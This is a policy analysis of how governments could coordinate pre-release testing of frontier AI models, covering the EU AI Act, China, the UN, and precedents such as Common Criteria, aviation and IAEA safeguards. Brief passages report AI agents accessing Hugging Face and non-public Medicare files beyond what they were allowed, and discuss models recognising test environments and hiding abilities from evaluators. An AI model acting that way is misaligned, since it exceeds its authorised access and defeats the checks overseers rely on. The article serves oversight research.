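Britain is good at getting people to attend its meetings on AI. On 4 December, King Charles presented a set of principles for AI at Buckingham Palace to executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia. The principles ask developers and deployers to share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", but their backers did not intend them to shape regulation. There is demand outside the AI industry for something firmer, and the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, has called for more international cooperation on testing new models, according to Cyprus Mail's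 *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

### The European Union

The European Union has the legal power that Britain lacks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Four articles of the Act matter most for testing.

| Article | What the Commission can do |
| --- | --- |
| 91 | Demand a developer's documents and any further information it needs to check compliance |
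| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, with access through a software interface or other means, including source code |
| 93 | Ask a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI Office can evaluate a model only when a developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate serious risks across the EU, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Act does not require the AI Office to test every model before release. A developer that refuses access can face a fine, which could be as much as €1.5 billion for a company with an annual turnover of €50 billion.

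There is little public evidence that the Commission has used these powers. By early December, no compulsory evaluation of a frontier model or fine for a frontier developer appears to have become public. Four months is a short time for an investigation, and the Commission could be requesting documents privately. But other governments cannot yet judge how the AI Office would run a test or whether a developer would resist.

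The AI Office's technical capacity is also hard to judge. It ran open models on hacking puzzles in the Network's third joint exercise but has published nothing comparable to Zero Energy. It has the power to appoint outside experts, which could fill some gaps if it can find firms that have the skills and no close ties to the developer. The Commission seems to recognise that more capacity is needed. Its July 2026 Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence aims to strengthen evaluation and create structured ways to get secure access to advanced systems, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

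The events of June show why access needed a plan. The EU had negotiated an agreement with Anthropic to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos 5. Shortly afterwards, the American export order led Anthropic to disable the model for everyone. On 30 June, access returned only for approved US government bodies and members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for companies that defend important software. The Commission's enforcement powers had not yet begun, and they would have helped little, because a fine can press a company to share a model only if the company's own government allows it.

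### Could a European method spread by law?

European rules have often spread beyond Europe because companies found it cheaper to follow one strict rule everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect". The same could happen with testing because a developer usually trains one model and sells it in many countries. A developer that has already paid for an evaluation required by European law can offer the same report when Japan or Canada asks for evidence. Those governments would save money by accepting the European format, and private testers would start to build their tools around it. A European method could then become the world standard without a treaty.

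However, neither the AI Act nor its Code of Practice specifies a testing protocol, so the duty to test might spread while results remain hard to compare. Companies would have a single European method to copy only if the AI Office published a preferred protocol or consistently accepted one method and rejected others.

Another limit is that the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so a foreign institute might never see the reports it would need to trust the method.

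Developers can also delay a European release. The Act's duties on models mainly apply to those on the EU market, and some of the strongest models of 2026, such as Claude Mythos 5.1, went first to a small group of users. A developer could use such a model for months, or sell it elsewhere, before having to show European regulators anything.

The EU would also harm itself by using its strongest powers. If the Commission ordered a model withdrawn, European companies and security agencies would lose a tool that attackers elsewhere might still have. The German Marshall Fund article describes full technological independence for Europe as neither achievable nor practical. Developers know that the Commission may therefore hesitate to withdraw a leading American model except in an extreme case.

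European law is therefore more likely to spread common documents and incident reports than a common testing method. This would still be useful, because the Network's members have not agreed on a reporting format.

### China

China has no single counterpart to UK AISI. In February 2025, a group of Chinese universities and research institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country in international discussions. Other bodies include the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), led by the scientist Zeng Yi, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute that also evaluates models.

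Chinese law already makes some testing compulsory. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public may have to pass a security assessment. A 2024 document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, later the basis for a national standard, explains how to prepare. A provider needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk, and at least 90% of the sampled replies must be acceptable. Most of these risks concern content, such as political speech, discrimination and infringement of others' rights. A pass therefore shows little about whether a model can break into a network or help someone make a weapon. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework has listed weapons knowledge and loss of control as risks since its first version in 2024, but it sets out no detailed test for either.

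Chinese experts have asked for something closer to what the Network does. Zeng Yi and the University of Cambridge's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh co-led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. Its contributors include people from Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and the British Standards Institution. The report recommends evaluations before deployment and capability thresholds set in advance for dangers that are widespread and hard to reverse. Its first proposal for cooperation is to coordinate safety evaluations so that they produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence".

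That is close to what British and American testers want, but the report represents only its writing group's views and leaves out military AI. It also assessed how ready 24 countries were to deal with frontier risks. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment relied on public information, so it may have missed secret arrangements.

The Chinese government's own proposals are broader and less specific about testing. It has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries, and in September a foreign ministry spokesman said that the UN should have a central role in AI governance (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), in Japanese). President Xi has also proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. These proposals could win support from countries that cannot afford American models, but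 they do not specify who would test a model, how, or who would see the result.

### The US–China dialogue

China and the United States have a narrower channel. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue. During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue it and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits.

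Testing became part of the public agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. This exchange would be modest but useful, because each side could explain how it tests models without handing one over or accepting the other's results.

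Trump and Xi made broader promises when they met in Shenzhen the following week. Trump announced on 20 November that they would establish "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain or when negotiations would begin. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, this agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. It also has little to do with testing models before release.

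The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Chinese-language report from Taiwan. Public reports do not make clear whether the round went ahead or what it achieved. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

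Gilad Abiri argues in the Chinese business publication Caixin that the US-China AI talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). This would be much harder to agree on than an alert channel, because the United States has no general law requiring a pre-release test. Its negotiators could describe what American developers do voluntarily, but could not promise that the developers would continue.

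### Should technical work include China?

The best argument for including China is that only its government can compel Chinese developers to test a model before they publish its weights. Once the weights are public, neither the US nor the Chinese government can recall every copy. UK AISI and CAISI could assess Kimi K3 once it was available, but an equally good test before release might have led the developer to change the model. Foreign testers would benefit if Chinese testers used sound methods, even if the two sides never exchanged a model.

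Common definitions would also help in an emergency. If China warned the United States that a model could attack networks unaided, American officials would want to know whether it had been tested on simple puzzles or a defended network, and how many times it had succeeded. With a shared reporting format, China could give these details in a few lines.

The security case against cooperation is serious because shared testing methods could help an attacker. A cyber range shows which defences its designers consider important, and good elicitation shows how to get more hacking ability out of a model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in November that the country should prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, and that China was probably the best equipped to carry one out. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions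 should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent argued that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks.

Trust is a further problem. American developers might share less with the Network if they thought Chinese officials would see the results, and foreign testers might doubt a favourable Chinese report that they could not check. Chinese officials could have the same doubts about CAISI, whose staff are said to have had to report informally to the White House.

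These objections are much stronger for some kinds of work than for others. Discussing how to count successes, report uncertainty or contain an agent during a test carries little risk. Inspect is already public, so excluding Chinese testers from discussions of how to use it would protect very little. Governments have good reason to share weapons questions, private cyber ranges and unreleased models only with close allies. Elicitation falls in between, since it includes both harmless advice, such as reporting the token budget, and material that could do harm, such as a set of prompts and tools that doubles a model's success at hacking.

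### The United Nations

The UN's new AI bodies have wide membership but no means of testing. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 researchers and released its first assessment on 1 July 2026. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting for governments and others, followed in Geneva that month. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Rebecca Finlay (2026) writes that the Panel assembles the evidence and the Dialogue turns it into direction for policymakers. Finlay co-led the Dialogue's session on safe and secure AI and heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that includes AI companies.

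The Panel's job is to assess existing research. It has no cyber range, and no developer has to give it a model. After OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face in July, the Panel called the incident "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control over AI, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. But the Panel depended on others to discover and investigate what the agents had done.

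Finlay proposes connecting the Panel with the Network so that they can define what to measure, and how, from a more global point of view. This is probably the UN's most useful role in testing. The Network's nine countries and the EU cover 35 of the UN's 193 member states. The other 158 use many of the same models but have no part in writing the Network's guidance. The Panel could collect their concerns, explain test results to governments without specialists, and point out dangers or languages that the institutes neglect.

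She compares the present situation to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits or crash tests, and cites the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, as a precedent. ICAO's members agree standards and national authorities certify the aircraft, which shows that a UN body can set standards without testing the technology itself. But those authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft under national law, and most countries have no comparable power over frontier models. A UN standard would therefore initially depend on a few national institutes and on companies' consent.

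The UN is also slow by the standards of AI development. The General Assembly plans an informal meeting on AI for 15 December 2026 to build support for the next Global Dialogue in May 2027. These meetings could produce useful definitions but could not keep a cyber test up to date. American opposition to "globalist regulation" also makes a binding UN rule unlikely in the near future. Biometric Update describes an alternative taking shape, in which the UN provides a place to coordinate, standards bodies write technical requirements, governments enforce rules and independent evaluators check compliance. Nobody has settled how to divide these responsibilities in detail.

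### Smaller members of the Network

The Network's smaller members could lead some of this work themselves. Singapore has the best record, having run the language tests and led the work on fraud and data leaks. Its institute has also studied how to test complete AI products, a practical concern for a country that builds on other countries' models. Japan helped lead the language tests, and South Korea hosted the Network's July 2026 meeting. Japan also has a diplomatic precedent in the Hiroshima AI Process, which it started as G7 chair in 2023. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) describes how that process led to a voluntary code of conduct on which leading AI companies agreed to report.

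Canada contributes research on how much testers should publish, and its institute agreed a partnership with UK AISI in 2025. The Canadian prime minister has reportedly warned about relying on American models, which suggests that Canada also wants dependable access. Australia has a direct interest in incident reports because an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on its Medicare statistics portal. A government review found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data, but Australia needed to know about the intrusion whether or not it tested models itself. Kenya is the Network's only African member, and tests in languages such as Swahili matter more to Kenyan users than additional tests in English.

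None of these countries can compel a leading American developer to hand over an unreleased model, but some have other bargaining power. The German Marshall Fund article points out that Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands hold crucial positions in the supply chain for AI chips, and that American export controls on frontier AI will need their help. In return, they could ask for early test results or guaranteed access to models.

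So far, that help has gone into supply chains rather than testing. On 15 November, Australia, Britain, Japan, Singapore and South Korea joined the United States and four other countries in signing a declaration on securing the technology and infrastructure behind AI. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) reports that the signatories will set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security. The reported terms do not promise the allies access to unreleased models, although the security working group would be an obvious place to ask for it.

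## Ways to coordinate testing across countries

Governments can share the work of testing without first choosing a leader. They could exchange results, test together, divide the work by type of danger, accept each other's tests, or give the job to one international body.

| Arrangement | What governments must agree first | What they must share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange of results | A reporting format, and the developer's permission to pass findings on | Findings, sometimes before the developer has fixed the problem |
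| Joint testing | A protocol, a start date and who may use the model | Test tasks, transcripts and access to the unreleased model |
| Division by domain | Who tests for what, and to what minimum quality | Findings and access to the model; each institute can keep its test questions |
| Mutual recognition | A protocol, a way to check each other's testers, and grounds for refusing a result | Methods, in enough detail for the other members to inspect them |
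| One international body | A charter, a budget, voting rules and a host country | Access to the model, test questions and knowledge of threats |

### How a new model would pass through each arrangement

In an exchange of results, institutes that have agreements with a developer get access to its finished model in the weeks before release, and each runs its own tests. Each institute then removes whatever its contract with the developer or its own government protects, and sends the remaining results to institutes abroad. A foreign institute that trusts a finding can skip its own test, and one that doubts it knows which result to check.

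The Paris Call, a declaration from a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron on 9 November 2026, is the closest thing to a plan for coordinating testing across countries. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories promised to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. Sensitive findings need a private channel. Britain and Canada plan to use the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand, according to the government text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Six of the Network's ten members are outside that partnership, so they might see only the public results.

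An exchange of test results could have helped in June, when American officials took Fable 5 off the market over a jailbreak. According to the German Marshall Fund, Anthropic later said that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. This is the company's own finding about its own product, but officials could have checked it in a day or two if they had comparable results from several institutes.

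An exchange is weak because members can stop contributing without breaking any rule, much as CAISI stopped publishing its reports. Developers can also hold results back. When Scale AI, an American company that tests models, announced a partnership with the US institute, it said developers could test once and share the results with institutes around the world "if desired". Developers with bad results have a reason not to share them. The subjects Scale AI named were also maths, reasoning and coding, which are only loosely related to security testing.

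In joint testing, the developer would freeze one version of the model and give all the institutes access to it on the same day. The teams would agree on the prompts, budgets and containment, run the test, read each other's transcripts and write one report. They could pool their runs if their set-ups were identical. In the earlier example of two institutes that recorded 3 and 6 successes in ten runs each, the pooled result is 9 in 20, with a 95% interval of about 23 to 68%. That is still wide, but narrower than either institute's own interval.

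The Network has not tried this on an unreleased model in its joint exercises. A government can also remove a partner at short notice, as the White House reportedly did to UK AISI in September. By mid-October the institute was working with the US government on the latest models, according to The Indian Express, so joint work between the two countries looks feasible when the US government wants it. A less visible risk is that partners who disagree will soften the report until everyone can sign it.

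If countries divided testing by domain, the developer would send the model to three institutes at once. One would test its hacking ability, another would test whether it helps with biological and chemical weapons, and a third would attack its safeguards. Each institute would share its results with the others, and each government would then make its own decision. The main advantage is that the country that writes the weapons test questions never has to send them abroad.

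Dividing the tests this way makes governments dependent on one another. They have to trust results they cannot check, and over time they may lose the staff who could judge them. CAISI would be a natural choice for the weapons tests because it can draw on classified knowledge, but its staffing problems would make relying on it risky. If a specialist institute fails, nobody covers its subject. Specialists may also miss dangers that span several subjects. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives the example of a cyberattack that spreads into a laboratory's biosafety procedures. A cyber team might stop once the model controlled the network, while the biology team might never give it a network to attack.

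Under mutual recognition, the developer would choose one member country, whose institute would run all the tests under an agreed protocol and issue a report. The other members would accept the report after checking that it was complete. They would need a right to refuse it, because developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient institute, and any mistake by the chosen institute would affect every member.

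Mutual recognition of test results would currently do little for developers, because most government testing is voluntary. A foreign certificate could save a testing institute work, but it would rarely release a developer from a legal duty to be tested. Recognition would help developers more if several countries made testing compulsory.

Under a single international body, developers would give their models to its staff, who would run every test and report the results to all members. National governments would still have to act on those results, since the body could hardly seize a model or block its sale. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the President of the Republic of Finland, asks UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". That wording would allow a body that inspects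 the work of national testers without running tests itself.

The call had 22 signatories at its launch on 21 September, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Half of the Network's members were represented, namely Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the statement creates no agency and defines no thresholds. Of its two sponsors, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, preferred a body inside the UN but wanted to keep other options open, while Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hoped the G7 and G20 would take up the idea, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

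An international tester would need access to more secrets than any of the other arrangements. Intelligence agencies would be reluctant to give it weapons knowledge if its staff included citizens of rival states, and a laboratory holding every unreleased frontier model would attract thieves. It could also be slow. The German Marshall Fund argues that existing international export control groups cannot keep up with AI because they decide by consensus and update their lists slowly. A testing body that also decided by consensus would probably have the same trouble.

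### What sharing would save

Suppose four countries each want three tests of a new model, one on cyberattacks, one on biological and chemical weapons, and one on safeguards. Each test takes one institute ten days, and an institute can run only one test at a time.

| Arrangement | Test campaigns | Days | Institutes that test for each danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate tests, one country after another | 12 | 120 | 4 |
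| Separate tests, all countries at once | 12 | 30 | 4 |
| One country tests and the others recognise the result | 3 | 30 | 1 |
| Three countries take one test each | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| The same, with the fourth country replicating one test | 4 | 10 | 2 for one danger, 1 for the others |

Institutes would save the most time by testing simultaneously, which cuts the total from 120 days to 30 and requires only a shared calendar. Dividing the work saves another 20 days and three-quarters of the labour. If institutes exchanged results, they could need anywhere from 3 to 12 testing campaigns, depending on how often they trusted each other enough to skip a test.

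Separate tests by all countries at once would take all 30 days that the American executive order allows. If the tests took ten days instead, the developer could use ten of the remaining 20 to repair a fault, and the institutes could use the other ten to test the repair.

The example overstates the benefit of dividing the work, because it assumes that all the institutes are free in the same week and that the developer can support them all at once. But it leaves out the work of building the tests, and sharing that would save much more.

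### The cost of using one method

The last column of the table shows what governments give up, which is the chance that one institute will catch a danger another has missed. The value of a second test depends on how far its errors overlap with those of the first. Suppose again that each test misses a dangerous ability with probability p = 0.2. The chance that both miss it is

p² + r·p(1−p)

where r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0, a miss by one test gives no information about the other, and only the first term remains. If r is 1, the two tests always fail together.

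| Correlation of errors (r) | Calculation | Chance that both tests miss the danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.04 + 0 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.04 + 0.08 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.04 + 0.16 | 20% |

One test alone would miss 20 out of 100 dangerous models. A second test with the same miss rate would catch 16 of those 20 if its errors were independent of the first test's, 8 if the two tests' errors had a correlation of 0.5, and none if their errors were identical.

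Shared methods raise r because testers who use the same method also share its faults. For example, an institute that copied the faulty tasks from the Network's third exercise would have been missing the same files. Two testers who set the same token limit will both stop too early if it is too low, and two who use the same automated judge will both pass the replies it wrongly marks as harmless. A model that recognises one simulated network as a test will probably recognise an identical one.

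Repeating a test exactly can catch bad luck and mistakes in running it, but a small institute may contribute more with a test of its own, even a fairly poor one. Suppose the main test misses 20% of dangers and the small institute's test misses 50%, but their errors are unrelated. Both tests will then miss a danger 10% of the time (0.2 × 0.5). If the second test were as good as the main one, but the correlation between their errors (r) were 0.5, both would miss a danger 12% of the time. With these numbers, the poor independent test is the better choice whenever r for the good one would be above about 0.38.

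Institutes can combine a common core of tests with independent ones. Each institute runs the same short set of tasks under the same protocol, then spends the rest of its time on tests it has designed itself. The core helps explain disagreements. If two institutes' core scores differ by more than chance allows, one of them has probably made a mistake in running it. If their core scores match but the results of their own tests differ, one may have found something that the other's method cannot detect. The Network's July 2026 guidance could supply the rules for an automated core, but members would have to write the rest, including any rules for testing agents or safeguards.

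The drawback is that the institutes lose some of the savings from dividing the work. How much independence is worthwhile depends on r, and the values above are only illustrations. Institutes could estimate r by testing models that researchers have deliberately trained to hide an ability, and counting how often two methods both miss the hidden ability. They would need dozens of such models to get a useful estimate, and deliberately hidden abilities might not resemble the ones that testers miss in practice.

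### The Common Criteria for security products

Other fields already rely on foreign tests. Mengesha identifies three features common to arrangements in nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and critical infrastructure: advance commitments to notify and coordinate, compatible procedures, and standing places to meet. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) examined seven American security regimes and found that they needed capable leadership, clear requirements, compliance checks and enforcement. Regimes weak in any of these worked less well.

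The closest precedent for a testing certificate is the Common Criteria, an international standard for assessing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. The vendor writes down its security claims and pays a licensed laboratory to check them. A national certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. About 30 countries accept these certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, but only some of them issue certificates.

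Mutual recognition of security certificates worked for several reasons. Countries without laboratories could join, so certificates were accepted in more markets. Members periodically assess each other's certification bodies, so they do not accept certificates on goodwill alone. Some governments also required certification for certain products they bought, which gave vendors a reason to pay for it.

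Members have been cautious about how much they recognise. The criteria have seven assurance levels, and a higher level means that evaluators examined the product more thoroughly, not necessarily that it is safer. The arrangement originally covered levels 1 to 4. Since a 2014 revision, it has generally covered only levels 1 and 2, unless the product meets a detailed profile that members and industry wrote together for its type. Deeper evaluations are harder to compare because they rely more on the evaluator's judgement. A smaller group of European countries accepted each other's evaluations at higher levels for products such as smart cards.

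The process also often takes many months, and the vendor has some control over the scope because it writes the claims. Certificates can also spread errors. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in how certain certified Infineon security chips generated encryption keys, and Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration, and vendors can ask for a review of later changes. AI developers update their products much more often, as OpenAI did with its safeguards after the GPT-5.5 jailbreak. A harder problem is that a test score can go out of date even when the developer changes nothing, because somebody may write better supporting software a month later that makes the same model more capable.

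The comparison with the Common Criteria fits safeguard tests better than capability evaluations. Common Criteria evaluations test whether a product can resist an attack, and safeguard tests check much the same thing for a model's protections. Capability evaluations test whether the model can carry out an attack, which evaluators don't need to test for in a product like a firewall.

### Aviation safety

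European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen compared AI with aviation at the G7 lunch on 17 June, according to tportal's *Von der Leyen*. She said that aircraft are tested before they fly, and that the United States and Europe could also lead on AI because they lead the world in air safety.

International recognition of aircraft safety certificates depends on the 1944 Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Under Article 33, members must recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness if the issuing country's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. Article 38 requires members to report where their own rules differ from those standards. ICAO also audits national authorities to check whether they can do their job. Countries have a strong reason to take part because an airline could hardly fly abroad if other countries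 rejected its certificates. For new aircraft designs, authorities such as the American and European ones have separate agreements on how far to rely on each other's approvals.

When countries rely on each other's safety tests, one regulator's mistake can spread to the others, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the aircraft, and other authorities relied heavily on its work. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and Europe's regulator carried out its own review before letting it fly again. They could do this because they still had the legal power and the engineers to stop relying on the American decision. Governments that recognise each other's AI tests would also need the legal power and technical staff to stop relying on them.

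Aviation rules handle later changes better than the Common Criteria do. A manufacturer must get a major design change approved before aircraft fly with it. A similar rule for AI could list the changes that require a new test, such as further training, new tools or weaker safeguards. Deciding which changes are major would be difficult. Engineers can usually work out which parts of an aircraft a modification will affect, whereas further training can change a model's behaviour in areas that nobody meant to change. The rule would also be impossible to enforce for an open-weight model once other people had downloaded and retrained it.

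Aviation authorities also had decades of accident investigations to learn from. Mengesha argues that AI institutions cannot develop this way, because the harm may be too severe and the time to respond too short, so they need ways to coordinate before the first disaster.

### Nuclear safeguards

Støre compared his proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is common, but IAEA inspectors have something easier to measure than an AI body would. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the agency verify the declaration. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, attach seals and install cameras. They use a fixed unit called the "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly what a country might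 need to make one bomb. If the books show 100 kilograms and the store holds 92, one significant quantity is unaccounted for.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safeguards work as well as they do because they combine a legal duty, permanent inspectors and a measurable quantity, and because countries that accept them find it easier to obtain civilian nuclear technology. But they failed to detect the secret weapons programme that Iraq ran before 1991 while inspectors visited its declared sites. That failure led the agency to seek wider access under an Additional Protocol in 1997. The safeguards also failed to stop North Korea from expelling its inspectors in 2002 and announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year.

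The comparison with nuclear inspections is weakest for the countries that matter most in AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require its five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept full safeguards, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect only the civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI agency would need to examine the leading developers, most of which are in two of those states, the United States and China.

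Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes the best case for the nuclear comparison by applying it to computing power. Training a frontier model takes huge, visible and expensive data centres, so an agency could concentrate on five to ten companies. Belfield adds that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the controlled nuclear goods. His proposed agency would begin with the institutes' evaluations and later monitor compliance and try out data centre audits. Countries without a certified system of regulation would lose the right to import advanced chips.

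This would help governments verify that nobody was training a large model in secret, but they would still have to test finished models to learn what those models could do. Belfield's plan also depends on computing power continuing to drive progress, and he accepts that major improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for it. He thinks building such institutions may take years or decades.

The nuclear comparison fails most clearly because a model's abilities can change after it is tested. New tools can change what a model is able to do, but they don't change the amount of plutonium in an eight-kilogram stock. A thief can also copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so a later count would show nothing missing. The agency's scale for classifying nuclear incidents would be easier to copy than its inspections. Mengesha points out that a standard vocabulary lets countries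 understand a report quickly, without arguing over definitions during a crisis.

### The US–EU plan for mutual recognition

Supporters of transatlantic testing can point to one official plan that mentions both cybersecurity and mutual recognition. In August 2025 the US and EU published a trade framework, which some sources call the Turnberry deal. The US Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union Framework* says that they "will commit to negotiate a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity", but gives no scope or deadline. It mentions AI only in the EU's plan to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. Brussels Signal (2025) noted that the statement had political weight but no legal force.

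Progress was slow over the following year. In May 2026, nine months after the two sides had promised the agreement, the European industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) wrote of an "urgent need to start working" on it. In July, American and European business federations were still urging the two sides to pursue mutual recognition of standards (Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic, *U.S. Chamber of Commerce and BusinessEurope Joint Statement*, 2026).

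DIGITALEUROPE's *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (2026) is the most detailed proposal for a first stage. EU and US officials would define product categories, compare their requirements and test methods, and then accept each other's test results for the requirements they had agreed on. They would try this first on radio equipment, such as phones and wireless routers. A 1998 recognition agreement already lets American assessment bodies check such equipment against EU rules, including cybersecurity rules.

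Such an agreement would almost certainly not cover frontier models at first. A laboratory that approves wireless routers checks whether they are secure and has no reason to test whether a chatbot could attack other routers. The legal structures don't match either. For general-purpose models, the AI Act relies on the developer's own evaluations and the AI Office's powers, rather than the independent assessment bodies that a recognition agreement normally covers. The Act does use such bodies for some high-risk AI systems, and Article 39 allows bodies from countries that have an agreement with the EU to do this work. An AI chapter would therefore be easier to write for high-risk systems than for the models that worry security agencies. In the United States, CAISI does not issue certificates, and the threshold in the executive order is classified.

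The German Marshall Fund suggests using the agreement instead as the basis for a transatlantic working group on frontier AI, which would settle disputes over export controls before they disrupt access. This could be useful even if the agreement never mentioned AI, since access has been the more urgent problem. But a working group can help only if Washington consults it. The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* lists the unpredictability of American policy among the main barriers to cooperation and describes a grand transatlantic agreement on AI as unfeasible for now.

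DIGITALEUROPE's proposed method may be more useful to AI testers than the agreement itself. UK AISI, CAISI and the AI Office could compare their cyber protocols to find out where they differ and which results each could already accept. They wouldn't need a treaty for that, but CAISI and the NSA would have to be willing to show their methods.

### Steps within reach

A common reporting format is the easiest step, and the Paris Call has given it some political support. Each entry in the repository would need to include the details of the set-up, the exact version of the model and the date of the test. Results could also expire on a set date, or when the developer makes a change that is on an agreed list, so that readers know when to stop relying on them.

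Participation is the main problem. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, six countries and ten companies backed the declaration, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The American and Chinese governments did not, and neither did Google or Meta. Canada and France were the only Network members among the six countries, though the US Treasury Secretary and representatives of Britain and Japan attended the meeting. It is also unclear how anyone will enforce the declaration. A repository could still start with results from the companies that signed and from tests of open-weight models, which anyone can run without permission.

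Pairs of countries could also realistically test models together. Britain and Canada say they will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and work on compatible standards "to enable recognition" of good security practices. Britain and the EU plan a digital partnership for 2027 that could include AI safety, although ITPro's *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* reports that they have not settled the details. These plans involve capable testers, but none guarantees them access to an unreleased American model.

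A bigger step would be for the institutes to try dividing the tests among themselves, starting with an open-weight model. Three could take one subject each while a fourth repeated one of the tests with its own method. They would learn whether they could finish in ten days, whether they trusted each other's results, and how often the two methods gave different results. If the trial went well, they could ask a developer to let them repeat it before a release.

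Full mutual recognition is further away. Governments would first need a protocol for testing agents and safeguards, a way to inspect each other's institutes, and probably a legal duty that foreign test results could satisfy. An international testing body would need all of that and the cooperation of the United States and China. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told a conference in Brussels on 29 September that the United States had publicly rejected international regulation but that the EU would keep seeking an agreement. She also called for the national institutes to cooperate more closely, which they can begin to do without a treaty.
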